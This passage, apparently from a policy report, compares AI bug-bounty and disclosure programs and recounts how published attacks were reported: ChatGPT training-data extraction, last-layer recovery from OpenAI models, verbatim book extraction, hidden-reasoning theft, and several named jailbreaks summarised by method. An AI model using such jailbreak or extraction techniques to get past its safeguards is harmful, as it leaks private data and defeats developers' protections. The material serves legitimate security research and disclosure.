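Anthropic "fully" supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks them to coordinate the timing. It also asks them not to reveal a flaw's existence or details to third parties or the public "until you have received written confirmation from us." The policy doesn't specify what Anthropic has to confirm. The confirmation is most likely permission to publish, but Anthropic separately promises to confirm that a flaw exists, and a hurried researcher could mistake that message for permission.

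The policy sets no deadline for the confirmation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to finish the investigation promptly, but a researcher who hears nothing further has no date after which she can publish under the policy. The old disclosure program also left the wait open-ended, but in it Anthropic promised to "collaborate expeditiously" on timely disclosure and, where applicable, to confirm its plan for a fix within an established timeline. The new policy contains neither promise. It refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but does not specify which rules apply if the two conflict.

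Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies, and Anthropic promises never to try to restrict this. This matters because many attacks work on more than one company's models. The promise is a little hard to reconcile with the ban on telling third parties about a flaw in Claude. A researcher who finds that the same attack works on Claude and Gemini would be safest giving Google only her Gemini test results.

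A researcher who breaks these terms can lose legal protection as well as the bounty. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that follow the policy in good faith, and it alone decides whether they did. Reports must be "unconditional," and researchers may not threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. A researcher who announces that she will publish after the usual 90 days isn't obviously making an irresponsible threat. But if she then publishes without the written confirmation, she hasn't followed the policy and may have lost its protection.

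Anthropic gives other companies much less time before disclosing flaws it finds in their software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, cut this window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. A separate policy generally covers outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own products.

The company presented the change as a response to AI tools that find flaws faster. That reasoning also applies to Anthropic's own servers, which other people can examine with similar tools, so it is hard to see why researchers who report flaws there should have no deadline. A 30-day limit would be harder to meet for memorized data if the fix required retraining the model.

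### Findings sent by email

The bounty's confidentiality terms probably don't bind someone who emails Anthropic about a jailbreak or an address the model recited. In the policy's paragraph on such reports, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem and sets no conditions on publishing. Its request to wait for written confirmation applies to "a discovered vulnerability." If Anthropic has classified a finding as model content rather than a vulnerability, the researcher has a good argument that she needn't wait.

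The same argument weakens her legal protection, because the safe harbor is also for research on vulnerabilities. Even if the bounty policy leaves her free to publish, Anthropic could still claim that her testing broke its ordinary terms of use. Before publishing, she could ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the safe harbor covers her work.

She would also need to check Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy. In late June 2026, the contact file on the company's website sent security reports to the new bounty's form but still named that policy as the one for them. The 2024 bounty announcement had also referred people with model safety concerns to the policy. The right email address is uncertain too, because the announcement and Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a collection of pages about its safety practices, direct jailbreak reports to "usersafety" rather than "modelbugbounty."

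A researcher can also go through an outside coordinator. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle security flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. In one of the jailbreaks, called Inception, the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then leads it into a second scenario where it has no safeguards.

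Publication doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. A researcher who worked with the center's staff has complained that Anthropic marked Inception as resolved, but that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude a few days before the company's stock market debut in November 2026. He also complained that Anthropic didn't answer his reports, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news site's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. This is only his account. Since the public bounty excludes jailbreaks, he had a good argument for going public without an answer. Someone who got no answer after reporting a flaw in Anthropic's servers would still have to wait for written confirmation before going public.

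## Mozilla's 0DIN: a third party that buys flaws in other companies' models

In June 2024, Mozilla launched the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which buys reports of flaws in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. Researchers can try to sell 0DIN findings that don't qualify for the developer's own bounty.

Mozilla borrowed the idea from conventional software security. Its launch announcement, *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, cites as precedents the security company iDefense, which began paying for flaws in any vendor's software in 2002, and TippingPoint, which followed in 2005 with the Zero Day Initiative. Mozilla argued that AI companies' bounties mostly covered the software around their models and not the models themselves.

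### What 0DIN buys

Under terms updated on October 2, 2026, 0DIN accepts flaws that affect the latest generation of commonly used models, commercial or open. Its main condition is that a model flaw must lie in the model itself, "as opposed to the software ecosystem around the model." If the chatbot memorized the stranger's address, the finding meets that condition. Anthropic's public bounty is nearly the reverse, covering infrastructure and code but not model content.

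If the address came from a connected mailbox, the researcher would have to submit to 0DIN's other track, which covers applications. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) announced this track in March 2026 with a list of 29 products, including coding agents and AI browsers. The attack has to start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorized action, such as sending a victim's files to an attacker. An attack that requires the victim to paste a prompt into her own agent doesn't qualify.

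The model prices below come from 0DIN's *Program Scope* as of June 2026.

| Finding | Price |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of weights and layers | $15,000 |
| Training-data extraction | None listed |
| Content manipulation (planting harmful or misleading material in what a model reads or writes) | $5,000 |
| Interpreter jailbreak (escaping the closed environment where a model runs code) | $2,500 |
| Guardrail jailbreak (getting forbidden content) | $500 to $1,000 |
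| Prompt extraction (revealing the hidden system prompt) | $100 |

These are guides, since every bounty is at 0DIN's discretion. Under its terms, 0DIN can also pay more for some jailbreaks, which are rated from low to high. A high rating can earn up to $5,000.

Neither the scope page nor the list of examples in the terms includes a category for training-data extraction. A report of it could still qualify, because the terms describe the list as incomplete, but 0DIN would have to decide how severe the leak was. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program* gives $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. 0DIN had defined such a category earlier, in January 2025. Its *Training Data Leakage* described a model producing "direct excerpts or unique identifiers" from its training set, such as a customer's support ticket reproduced nearly word for word with personal details. The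 stranger's address and copyrighted text would both meet that definition, which doesn't exclude public data, though its example is a private ticket.

A researcher can find out whether the category still exists without revealing her method. 0DIN recommends sending a short abstract that names the affected models, and promises to reply within three business days with a decision on scope and a likely price range.

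### Weights, and the odd example

0DIN's scope page defines weights disclosure as "extracting or deducing" a model's parameters and architectural details. "Deducing" fits the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which calculates a model's last layer from its answers. But 0DIN's terms describe the category as extracting a closed model's intellectual property "such that it can be replicated," and nobody can replicate a model from its last layer alone. An analyst could therefore accept the attack under the first wording and reject it under the second.

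Distillation, by contrast, replicates a model's abilities without revealing its parameters, so it fits the wording of the terms better than that of the scope page.

In 0DIN's example of *Weights and Layers Disclosure*, a researcher retrieves the weights by exploiting the "model-serving infrastructure," which is surely part of the software around the model. Read strictly, the rule that a flaw must lie in the model would exclude this example, which makes the category harder to interpret. 0DIN probably cares more about the stolen weights than about how they were taken, but a researcher who wants to report an exposed server should ask 0DIN first. The developer's own security program is the more obvious buyer for that report.

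### Jailbreaks have to work on more than one subject

Since March 2026, 0DIN has required guardrail jailbreaks to produce forbidden content in at least two of the categories it tests, such as drug synthesis, weapons of mass destruction and copyright violation. Eddings argues that a jailbreak limited to one subject probably exploits a narrow gap in the model's training, which the developer can patch, while a broader one points to a structural weakness.

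0DIN measures this breadth with a formula called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F)$$

$V$ and $M$ are the shares of vendors and models affected, $R$ is how well the method adapts to different subjects, and $F$ is the quality of the forbidden output. A jailbreak that gets full marks for $R$ and $F$ but affects only one of five vendors and one of ten models scores 6.65. It would score 10 if it affected all of them.

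0DIN treats some training-data extraction as jailbreaking, because copyright violation includes reproducing a book word for word. But a method that extracts only books no longer qualifies as a guardrail jailbreak, however reliable it is, because it covers only one category. A researcher with such a method would have to report it as training-data extraction, without knowing whether 0DIN would accept it or what it would pay.

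### Exceptions for particular models

The kinds of flaws 0DIN buys vary by model. On its June 2026 scope page, 0DIN marks weights disclosure "N/A" for BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience. Anyone can download BLOOM's weights, so there is nothing to disclose. Meta's Llama 4 models aren't marked this way, although Meta published their weights too. The omission probably makes no difference, because 0DIN's terms limit weights disclosure to closed models.

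The page lists prompt extraction as "N/A" for every model, including the entry for "other models," so 0DIN doesn't currently seem to pay the $100 price for anything. 0DIN doesn't explain this, but for Command R it links to Cohere's public documentation.

0DIN also refuses drug-related jailbreaks of Claude, Command R and several other models. For Grok, Amazon's Nova and a few others, it refuses both drug-related jailbreaks and those that produce copyrighted text. Again it gives no reason, but it may already have plenty of drug-related jailbreaks, since a large share of its published reports concern drug synthesis.

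### From submission to publication

After the optional abstract, the researcher submits the full details through 0DIN's website. 0DIN tries to validate the flaw within two weeks and tells her early if it needs longer. She must keep the details confidential during this period.

If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split the bounty. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter gets the full amount, the second gets half, and the third gets a fifth.

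0DIN and the researcher then agree on a contract, and 0DIN commits to submit payment within 30 days. The researcher must provide government photo identification and a US tax form, even if she wants to stay publicly anonymous.

0DIN contacts the developer only after the contract, and provides an overview of the flaw. The developer can opt in to receive the full report. For an application flaw, 0DIN waits up to 120 days before publishing if the developer responds. If three attempts over two weeks get no response, it publishes within 30 days.

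0DIN sets no deadline for publishing model flaws. It publishes a flaw when it decides, in its "sole discretion," that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models," and the researcher must keep it confidential until then. If OpenAI fixed a flaw that still worked on Gemini, she might have to wait for Google to fix it too. She could wait even longer if the flaw exposed a memorized passage, because such passages are hard to remove from a model.

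A researcher who reports a flaw to the developer first could lose the sale to 0DIN, which wants flaws that are "unreported / non-public." If 0DIN declines to buy, its confidentiality rule ends with the validation period, and she can then report the flaw to the developer.

### What 0DIN sells

0DIN turns the reports it buys into products. Customers of its threat feed get the full prompts, variations on them, and signatures for detecting the attack. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model can use these to block a jailbreak before the model's developer fixes it.

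0DIN also makes a scanner that tries known attacks on a customer's system. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the free version launched with 179 community tests and six from the bounty program. The paid version has nearly 500 tests based on flaws that 0DIN hasn't yet published.

Confidentiality therefore restricts the researcher much more than the buyer. She may not discuss her finding, while 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page advertises "hundreds of days of early access" for customers. The page counted 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones in August 2026. By November, the hidden total had risen to 796, and the public total hadn't changed.

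This gives 0DIN a commercial reason to publish slowly, since early access is worth more the longer it lasts. There is no evidence that 0DIN delays publication for this reason, and many of the unpublished flaws may still work. But 0DIN alone decides when a model flaw is safe to publish, and outsiders can't check that decision.

Other organizations that handle flaws in other companies' products set different limits on early access. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* says customers may get protection filters as soon as the initiative notifies the vendor, which is also a form of early access. The security company Securin promises vendors "No Data Monetisation" in its *Disclosure Policy*, which also limits unpublished details to staff who need them.

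Early access is riskier when the flaw is a leak of personal data. Thal (2026) reports in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* that the detailed records include the model's responses as well as the prompts. If a response contains a stranger's address, a complete record would give it to every customer. 0DIN's terms have no rule about removing such data, so the researcher should blank out as much as she can while leaving enough to validate the flaw. Most records in the free public dataset contain only a summary, which makes them safer but less useful for research.

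### What it has published

0DIN doesn't appear to have published any reports of disclosed model weights, or any that it classified as training-data leakage. Nearly all its public reports concern jailbreaks, and most of those are rated low.

Several of those jailbreaks do reproduce protected text, however. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Dialect Transition" Tactic* describes a method that gets several models to repeat copyrighted works word for word. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Placeholder Injection" Tactic* describes another, which breaks up the text with filler, so a filter that looks for exact passages could easily miss it. 0DIN made this second method one of the six bounty tests in its free scanner. Other public reports describe a similar attack on Grok 2 and 3, and a way to get quotations from a protected article.

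If the models produced these texts from memory, the reports describe training-data extraction, even though they are labeled as jailbreaks. The public summaries don't establish that, because a model might also have copied text from a web search or invented a convincing quotation. The label could affect the reward, since 0DIN rated these jailbreaks low, which earns up to $500, and might rate a leak of training data higher.

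The published case closest to the stranger's address involves Windows product keys. *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys* (Figueroa, 2025) reports that a researcher got ChatGPT to output valid keys by disguising the request as a game. Figueroa, who manages 0DIN's bounty product, wrote that the keys were already common on public forums and that the same method might extract personal information. 0DIN blanked out the key it showed. TechSpot reported that the bank Wells Fargo used one of the keys. Both accounts can be true, because a company's key may end up on a forum without its consent.

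### The case for a third-party buyer

The simplest argument for 0DIN is that it pays for findings many developers refuse. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a version of the study by Piao and colleagues, found that harmful outputs were in scope in only 45% of the cases where policies addressed them. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, far less than the $50,000 OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak, but researchers don't need to be selected to sell to 0DIN.

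A third party is also well placed to handle a flaw that several developers share. Each developer sees only the effect on its own products, and a researcher who reports to five companies has to follow five sets of rules. 0DIN can test many models, contact all the developers and give extra weight to flaws that affect more models.

The CERT Coordination Center provides similar coordination but doesn't buy flaws. When it handled two jailbreaks in 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek concluded that the "internal parameters" and system prompt its model had apparently revealed were hallucinations, according to a reply reproduced in Cullen (2025). Such a leak is hard for an outside buyer to judge because, unlike DeepSeek, the buyer can't check the output against the real parameters and system prompt.

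This is a serious problem for reports of stolen weights and extracted training data. 0DIN agrees to buy a report before it notifies the developer, so it may have to decide whether to pay $15,000 for a closed model's weights before it can ask the only company able to confirm them. 0DIN could search the web for an address extracted from training data, but that would confirm only addresses that were already public, so the most sensitive leaks are the hardest to verify. Jailbreaks are much easier to verify because anyone can read the output and see that it contains forbidden instructions.

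0DIN's customers may also have less use for reports about extraction. A company that builds on another developer's model can block a known prompt, but it can't retrain the model or protect the developer's weights. Jailbreak reports are easier to verify and sell, which may partly explain why they dominate what 0DIN publishes.

A buyer can't make the developer fix anything, either. In December 2025 the Zero Day Initiative reported a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers software that could let a malicious file run code on a victim's computer. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers GLM4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), a bounty program rejected the report as out of scope the next day. The initiative then told the vendor it would publish on December 18. 0DIN can put similar pressure on an application's maker, but its policy sets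 no date for publishing a model flaw that the developer ignores.

### Permission to test

0DIN can pay a researcher for attacking ChatGPT, but it can't authorize the attack. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* has a safe harbor for research on Mozilla's own products. 0DIN's terms have none, and a safe harbor from Mozilla wouldn't stop OpenAI from closing the researcher's account or taking legal action under OpenAI's terms of service. 0DIN encourages researchers to use test accounts and avoid disrupting services, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

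The problem is smallest for open models, which a researcher can run on her own computer without touching the developer's servers. She could search them for memorized personal data and offer what she finds to 0DIN. She can't avoid the problem this way for weights disclosure, because 0DIN buys it only for closed models. A query-based attack would require sending queries to a service whose owner may never have agreed to the test.

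## How three published attacks were reported

0DIN can't authorize researchers to attack another company's model, but that company can, and OpenAI did for one of the three attacks described here. One attack recovered training data from ChatGPT, another recovered a layer of some OpenAI models, and the third recovered novels from four companies' models. In each case, the researchers published whom they told and when.

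### Training data from ChatGPT, 2023

On July 11, 2023, while working on a different paper, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that an odd kind of prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. He and his colleagues didn't understand at first what they had found. On July 31 they discovered that long passages of ChatGPT's output also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on August 30, discussed the attack with the company, and published on November 28, 90 days after sending the draft. These dates come from their blog post about the work, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

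In early August, while the team was keeping the attack private, several other people independently found the same odd behavior, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. They didn't realize that the model was reproducing its training data, so only that explanation remained secret.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and nine coauthors report that $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 different memorized passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. They also found memorized personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs they checked. They estimated that someone with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte of text.

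The team could show most of this without OpenAI's help because they had assembled nine terabytes of public text to search for matches. They also checked 494 outputs by hand on Google, which raised the number of matches in that sample from 70 to 150. If ChatGPT had output private training data, neither method could have confirmed it.

The researchers sent early drafts to OpenAI and to the makers of the public models they had studied, including GPT-Neo, Falcon and LLaMA. The attack on ChatGPT didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, which made it less risky to publish. They described the method in full and printed a complete transcript and 100 of the longest passages, because by then they considered this safe and wanted to warn developers against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards.

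OpenAI seems to have blocked the attack in ChatGPT before the paper came out. A reporter for 404 Media tried it and got a refusal (*Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*), but a reporter for The Decoder found that it still worked on a version of GPT-3.5 that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). Nasr and his colleagues don't name Microsoft among the companies they told. One reporter's test is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer's fix may not reach every company that sells access to its model.

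The team expected any quick fix to be incomplete. They wrote in their blog post that blocking the prompt patches one exploit but does not fix the underlying vulnerability.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, describes two attacks on ChatGPT and similar products. Cooper, one of its authors, explains that the team also used fine-tuning, a form of additional training that OpenAI sells to customers. After fine-tuning, ChatGPT reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training data.

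Neither the 2023 paper nor the blog post mentions a bounty. OpenAI had opened its bounty program exactly three months before Nasr's discovery, and the program's rules excluded most problems with model output.

### A layer of OpenAI's models, 2024

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked on those.

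Carlini and colleagues also asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models. OpenAI agreed, and the team attacked five models that were available on January 1, 2024. The table shows what the team published about each model.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
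| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last three costs are estimates because the team chose not to recover those layers, in order to keep the weights secure. (In one passage they write that the layer attack worked on all five models, but the notes to their results contradict this.)

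Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too, but the paper gives no measurements for it. The team says OpenAI's models were the only commercial ones they could get advance permission to attack. This is a little surprising, since nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, then asked the team not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The team agreed. It published the other three because OpenAI had since retired those models and the numbers could no longer do any harm, and it deleted all the data from the attack. OpenAI therefore had much more influence over this paper than over the one about ChatGPT's training data, where the team already had its results when it first wrote to the company.

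Google changed its API after the 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted requests that adjust the scores of particular tokens and also return the resulting probabilities. The attack costs about a tenth as much when an attacker can do both at once, so the restriction made it more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so its models weren't vulnerable. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the major developers have since removed the kinds of query that the attack used.

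The team published later in March. By then, Finlayson and colleagues had studied GPT-3.5 without any such agreement. Between February 1 and 19, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a slightly newer version of the model, and they estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000. Their measurements suggested a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought the true width was probably 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the measurement too high. From this they guessed that the model had about 7 billion parameters, assuming a conventional design.

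OpenAI's request therefore kept the confirmed numbers unpublished, but others still published an estimate of the same kind. That estimate may be wrong, and readers can't check it against the widths that Carlini's team withheld. Still, the episode supports one of the team's reasons for publishing, which was that if two groups had found the same flaw at about the same time, malicious attackers were likely to find it too, whether or not anyone wrote about it.

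Carlini and his colleagues don't mention a bounty in the paper or in their blog post. Google's 2023 criteria, which listed model theft by name, were less than three months old when the team sent its notices.

### Novels from four companies' models, 2025

The third attack recovered text from books that anyone can buy. Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang published *Extracting books from production language models* in January 2026. They gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and measured how much of the rest each model reproduced. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

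| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the team's attempts on books still under copyright recovered no more than 10% of the text. The costs don't include the search for a working jailbreak. The team also warns against using these figures to rank the models, because it chose different settings for each one.

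This is strong evidence of memorization. The team counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, which no model would produce by luck. As a check, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, long after the models had finished training, and none of the four models could continue it.

The team discovered in August 2025 that the method worked. On September 9 they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. They report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice, but don't mention a reply from xAI.

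On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. They don't attribute this to their report, and Anthropic may have been retiring an old model. The method still worked on some of the systems, which they don't name, when the waiting period ended on December 9. They published anyway the following month.

A 90-day delay usually keeps criminals from using a flaw before the company can fix it. Criminals had little to gain in this case. Extracting a whole book from Claude often cost more than $100, and Ahmed and his colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate one. The companies had more at stake, because several of them were defending copyright lawsuits. In two US rulings in 2025, the judges noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could output substantial copies of their works. The researchers showed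 that some commercial models could do this with some books. If they had reported their results only to the companies, copyright owners might never have learned of them.

Copyright also limited what the team could publish. They released full comparisons of Claude's output with *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain, but only short excerpts from books still under copyright. Like the earlier teams, they don't mention a bounty.

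### A dispute over a later book paper

Results like these can end up in court, so it matters whether they are sound. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) reports that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, pooled from generated text about 100 times the length of the book. The prompts also included detailed plot summaries, which may have leaked some of the wording. He accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are real extraction.

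The lead author sent Cooper a draft before publication, and Cooper replied privately with some of his concerns, including that the paper didn't report what the experiments cost. He made his objections public in September 2026, after current and prospective plaintiffs began asking him about using the paper as evidence. He describes this as "responsible disclosure," the security practice of reporting a flaw privately before publicizing it, although he had reported his concerns to fellow researchers rather than to a company.

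### Hidden reasoning, 2026

The companies responded faster to an attack published in August 2026. Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. To avoid storing it themselves, they send it encrypted to the customer's computer, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that they could get a company's weaker models to reveal the hidden reasoning of its stronger ones.

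The attack helps with distillation, though it recovers neither weights nor training data. The team estimated that decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning would cost about $720. They couldn't compare the decoded reasoning with the original, but for most inputs its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the company reported.

The attack also exposed private data. Developers sometimes publish records of their sessions with AI agents without knowing what the encrypted parts contain. The team decoded 315,320 encrypted blocks from public records and found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses belonging to real users. Some of these secrets did not appear in the visible conversation. Users may have removed some of them before sharing the text, but they could not see or edit the encrypted copy.

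Another researcher, Green, had reported the underlying flaw to the companies in May 2026. According to Green, they didn't acknowledge that it had any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and then gave the companies full technical details and their early findings about leaked data. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the attack later stopped working.

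The leaked passwords may have made the difference. Green had shown that customers could reuse the encrypted text outside its original conversation, which sounds minor, while Panfilov's team showed that strangers could use this to read people's secrets. The companies may also have been working on a fix since May.

Panfilov and his colleagues don't say how long they waited, but they ran tests in July and published the paper in August, so they can hardly have waited 90 days. There was less reason to wait once the attack had stopped working. They deleted the secrets they recovered and also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. They don't mention a bounty in their account of the disclosure, even though OpenAI's safety program had covered leaks of hidden reasoning since March.

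### No known payments

There is no public record of a company paying a bounty for any of these attacks, or for any other training-data extraction or model stealing through queries. Companies may have paid such bounties without disclosing them, since they rarely itemize what they pay for and often require researchers to keep their findings confidential. The closest published examples are the 0DIN jailbreaks that got models to repeat copyrighted text, though that text may not have come from memorized training data.

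The research teams may never have asked for money. If a team had received a payment from the company whose product it tested, it would probably have disclosed it, because readers would want to know. Ahmed and his colleagues, for example, disclose their fellowships and grants, and Cooper's past employment at Microsoft.

### What the reports have in common

The three main cases are not fully independent. Eight of the ten people who wrote the ChatGPT paper also worked on the attack that recovered OpenAI's weights, and Cooper co-wrote all three papers. The similarities between the cases may therefore reflect the habits of one group of researchers more than a field-wide standard.

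Most of these people had research jobs at large institutions. The ChatGPT paper had ten authors, seven of whom listed Google DeepMind as an employer or affiliation. The weight-recovery paper had 14, nine of whom did the same. The book paper came from researchers at Stanford and Yale, and Cooper was a full-time Microsoft employee until December 2025, which covers the experiments and most or all of the waiting period. Researchers in jobs like these can treat the paper as the reward and spend months on a finding that no program will pay for.

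All three teams also used a 90-day waiting period. Ahmed and his colleagues cite the policy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team that extracted ChatGPT's training data and the team that extracted the novels published when the period ended, although the models still contained the memorized text. Carlini's team made sure that Google and OpenAI had put defenses in place before publishing.

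Each team wrote to the companies directly, and none describes going through a bounty platform or an outside coordinator. This may have been easier for them than for most researchers. Eric Wallace worked on the ChatGPT paper while at UC Berkeley and had moved to OpenAI by the time the weight-recovery paper, which he co-wrote, appeared. An independent researcher who sent OpenAI the same email would have been less likely to get permission to attack its models, or to find someone there to confirm a number that the company wanted to keep secret.

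## The same findings under each program's rules

Researchers without contacts at the AI companies have to go by the published rules, which can treat the same finding very differently. The table below applies the rules of all six programs to six findings. Each entry is for a researcher who is the first to report the finding, has no invitation to a private program, and found it in the company's own model (or, for 0DIN, in any current commercial model). The phone number in the table belongs to a private person who never published it.

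"Paid" means the rules offer money for this kind of finding, although a particular report may still not qualify. "Unpaid" means the company accepts such reports but gives no reward, because it rates the flaw low or handles it as feedback. "Excluded" means the rules rule out the finding or have no category it could plausibly fit. "Unclear" means an analyst could reasonably decide either way.

| Finding | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft (Copilot) | Meta | Anthropic | 0DIN |
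|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Date of rules* | *Oct. 2025* | *Mar. 2026* | *Oct. 2026* | *2025* | *May 2026* | *June and Oct. 2026* |
| Memorized public text | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unclear | Unpaid | Unclear |
| Memorized private phone number | Unclear | Unclear | Paid | Paid | Unclear | Unclear |
| Long passage of a copyrighted book | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unclear | Unpaid | Unclear |
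| Final layer recovered through queries | Excluded | Unclear | Paid | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Imitation trained by distillation | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded | Unclear |
| Hidden reasoning revealed in an output | Unclear | Paid | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The rules clearly offer money in only four of the 36 combinations, and 20 are unclear. In most of the unclear cases, the rules don't mention the finding, but a broader phrase might cover it.

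### Where the answer depends on interpretation

Microsoft and Meta would pay for the private phone number, since both name training-data extraction in their programs. Google might pay up to $15,000 for it as sensitive data exfiltration, or might pay nothing. It shouldn't matter much whether the researcher calls it a security flaw or an abuse issue, because a single panel reviews all reports. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google promises "the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables." Infosecurity Magazine also reports that researchers must verify their own findings before submitting them. That could hurt her, because she may be able to check that the number is real but not that the model learned it in training.

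At OpenAI, her report depends on the case-by-case clause, which requires a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy. Her best evidence may be the company's account of its own safeguards. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of an international reporting scheme, describes how the company filters out websites that mainly collect personal information, then trains its models to refuse requests for private data, "even where that information is available on the public web." A chatbot that outputs the number has therefore failed to do what OpenAI specifically trained it to do. The same argument would apply to a number on an old web page, which an analyst might otherwise dismiss as public. But an analyst could still reject the report under the old exclusion of prompts and responses.

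Anthropic's analysts would probably direct her to the unpaid email address for model problems. 0DIN lists no price for training data and would have to decide how severe the leak was.

Getting a model to reproduce a long passage from a copyrighted book earns no reward from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google wants people to report copyright problems through the product's feedback function, according to *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Microsoft would probably classify a published book as public data and rate the flaw low, while OpenAI and Anthropic would treat the passage as the content of a response. But OpenAI does try to prevent such passages by removing duplicate documents from its training data to make memorization less likely, training its models to refuse to recite copyrighted text, and filtering the output. A method that reliably gets past the filter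 defeats a particular piece of software, so it looks more like an ordinary bug than a false answer does.

0DIN would pay for the method if it also worked on a second forbidden subject. Meta's invitation to report extracted training data makes no exception for books, but an analyst could decide that reciting one isn't a privacy or security issue. Public text such as a website's terms of service gets much the same treatment as the book, for the simpler reason that its exposure harms no one.

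Of the six programs, only OpenAI's mentions hidden reasoning in its rules. Under the others, whether extracted reasoning qualifies may depend on whose session it came from. Microsoft's severity guide excludes extraction of a product's hidden instructions but rates extraction of another user's confidential input as important. The guide's categories don't include reasoning, but reasoning often repeats what the user typed, so extracting it from someone else's session might count as extracting their input. Microsoft can also classify unlisted flaws at its discretion. Google could treat the passwords that Panfilov and colleagues decoded as a leak of sensitive data, but dismiss a model's reasoning about the researcher's own question as a content issue.

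The method would also matter at Anthropic. A jailbreak that gets the model to repeat its reasoning is a content issue, but reusing encrypted text that the API should have rejected is arguably a flaw in Anthropic's code.

### Is the final layer "exact" or "complete"?

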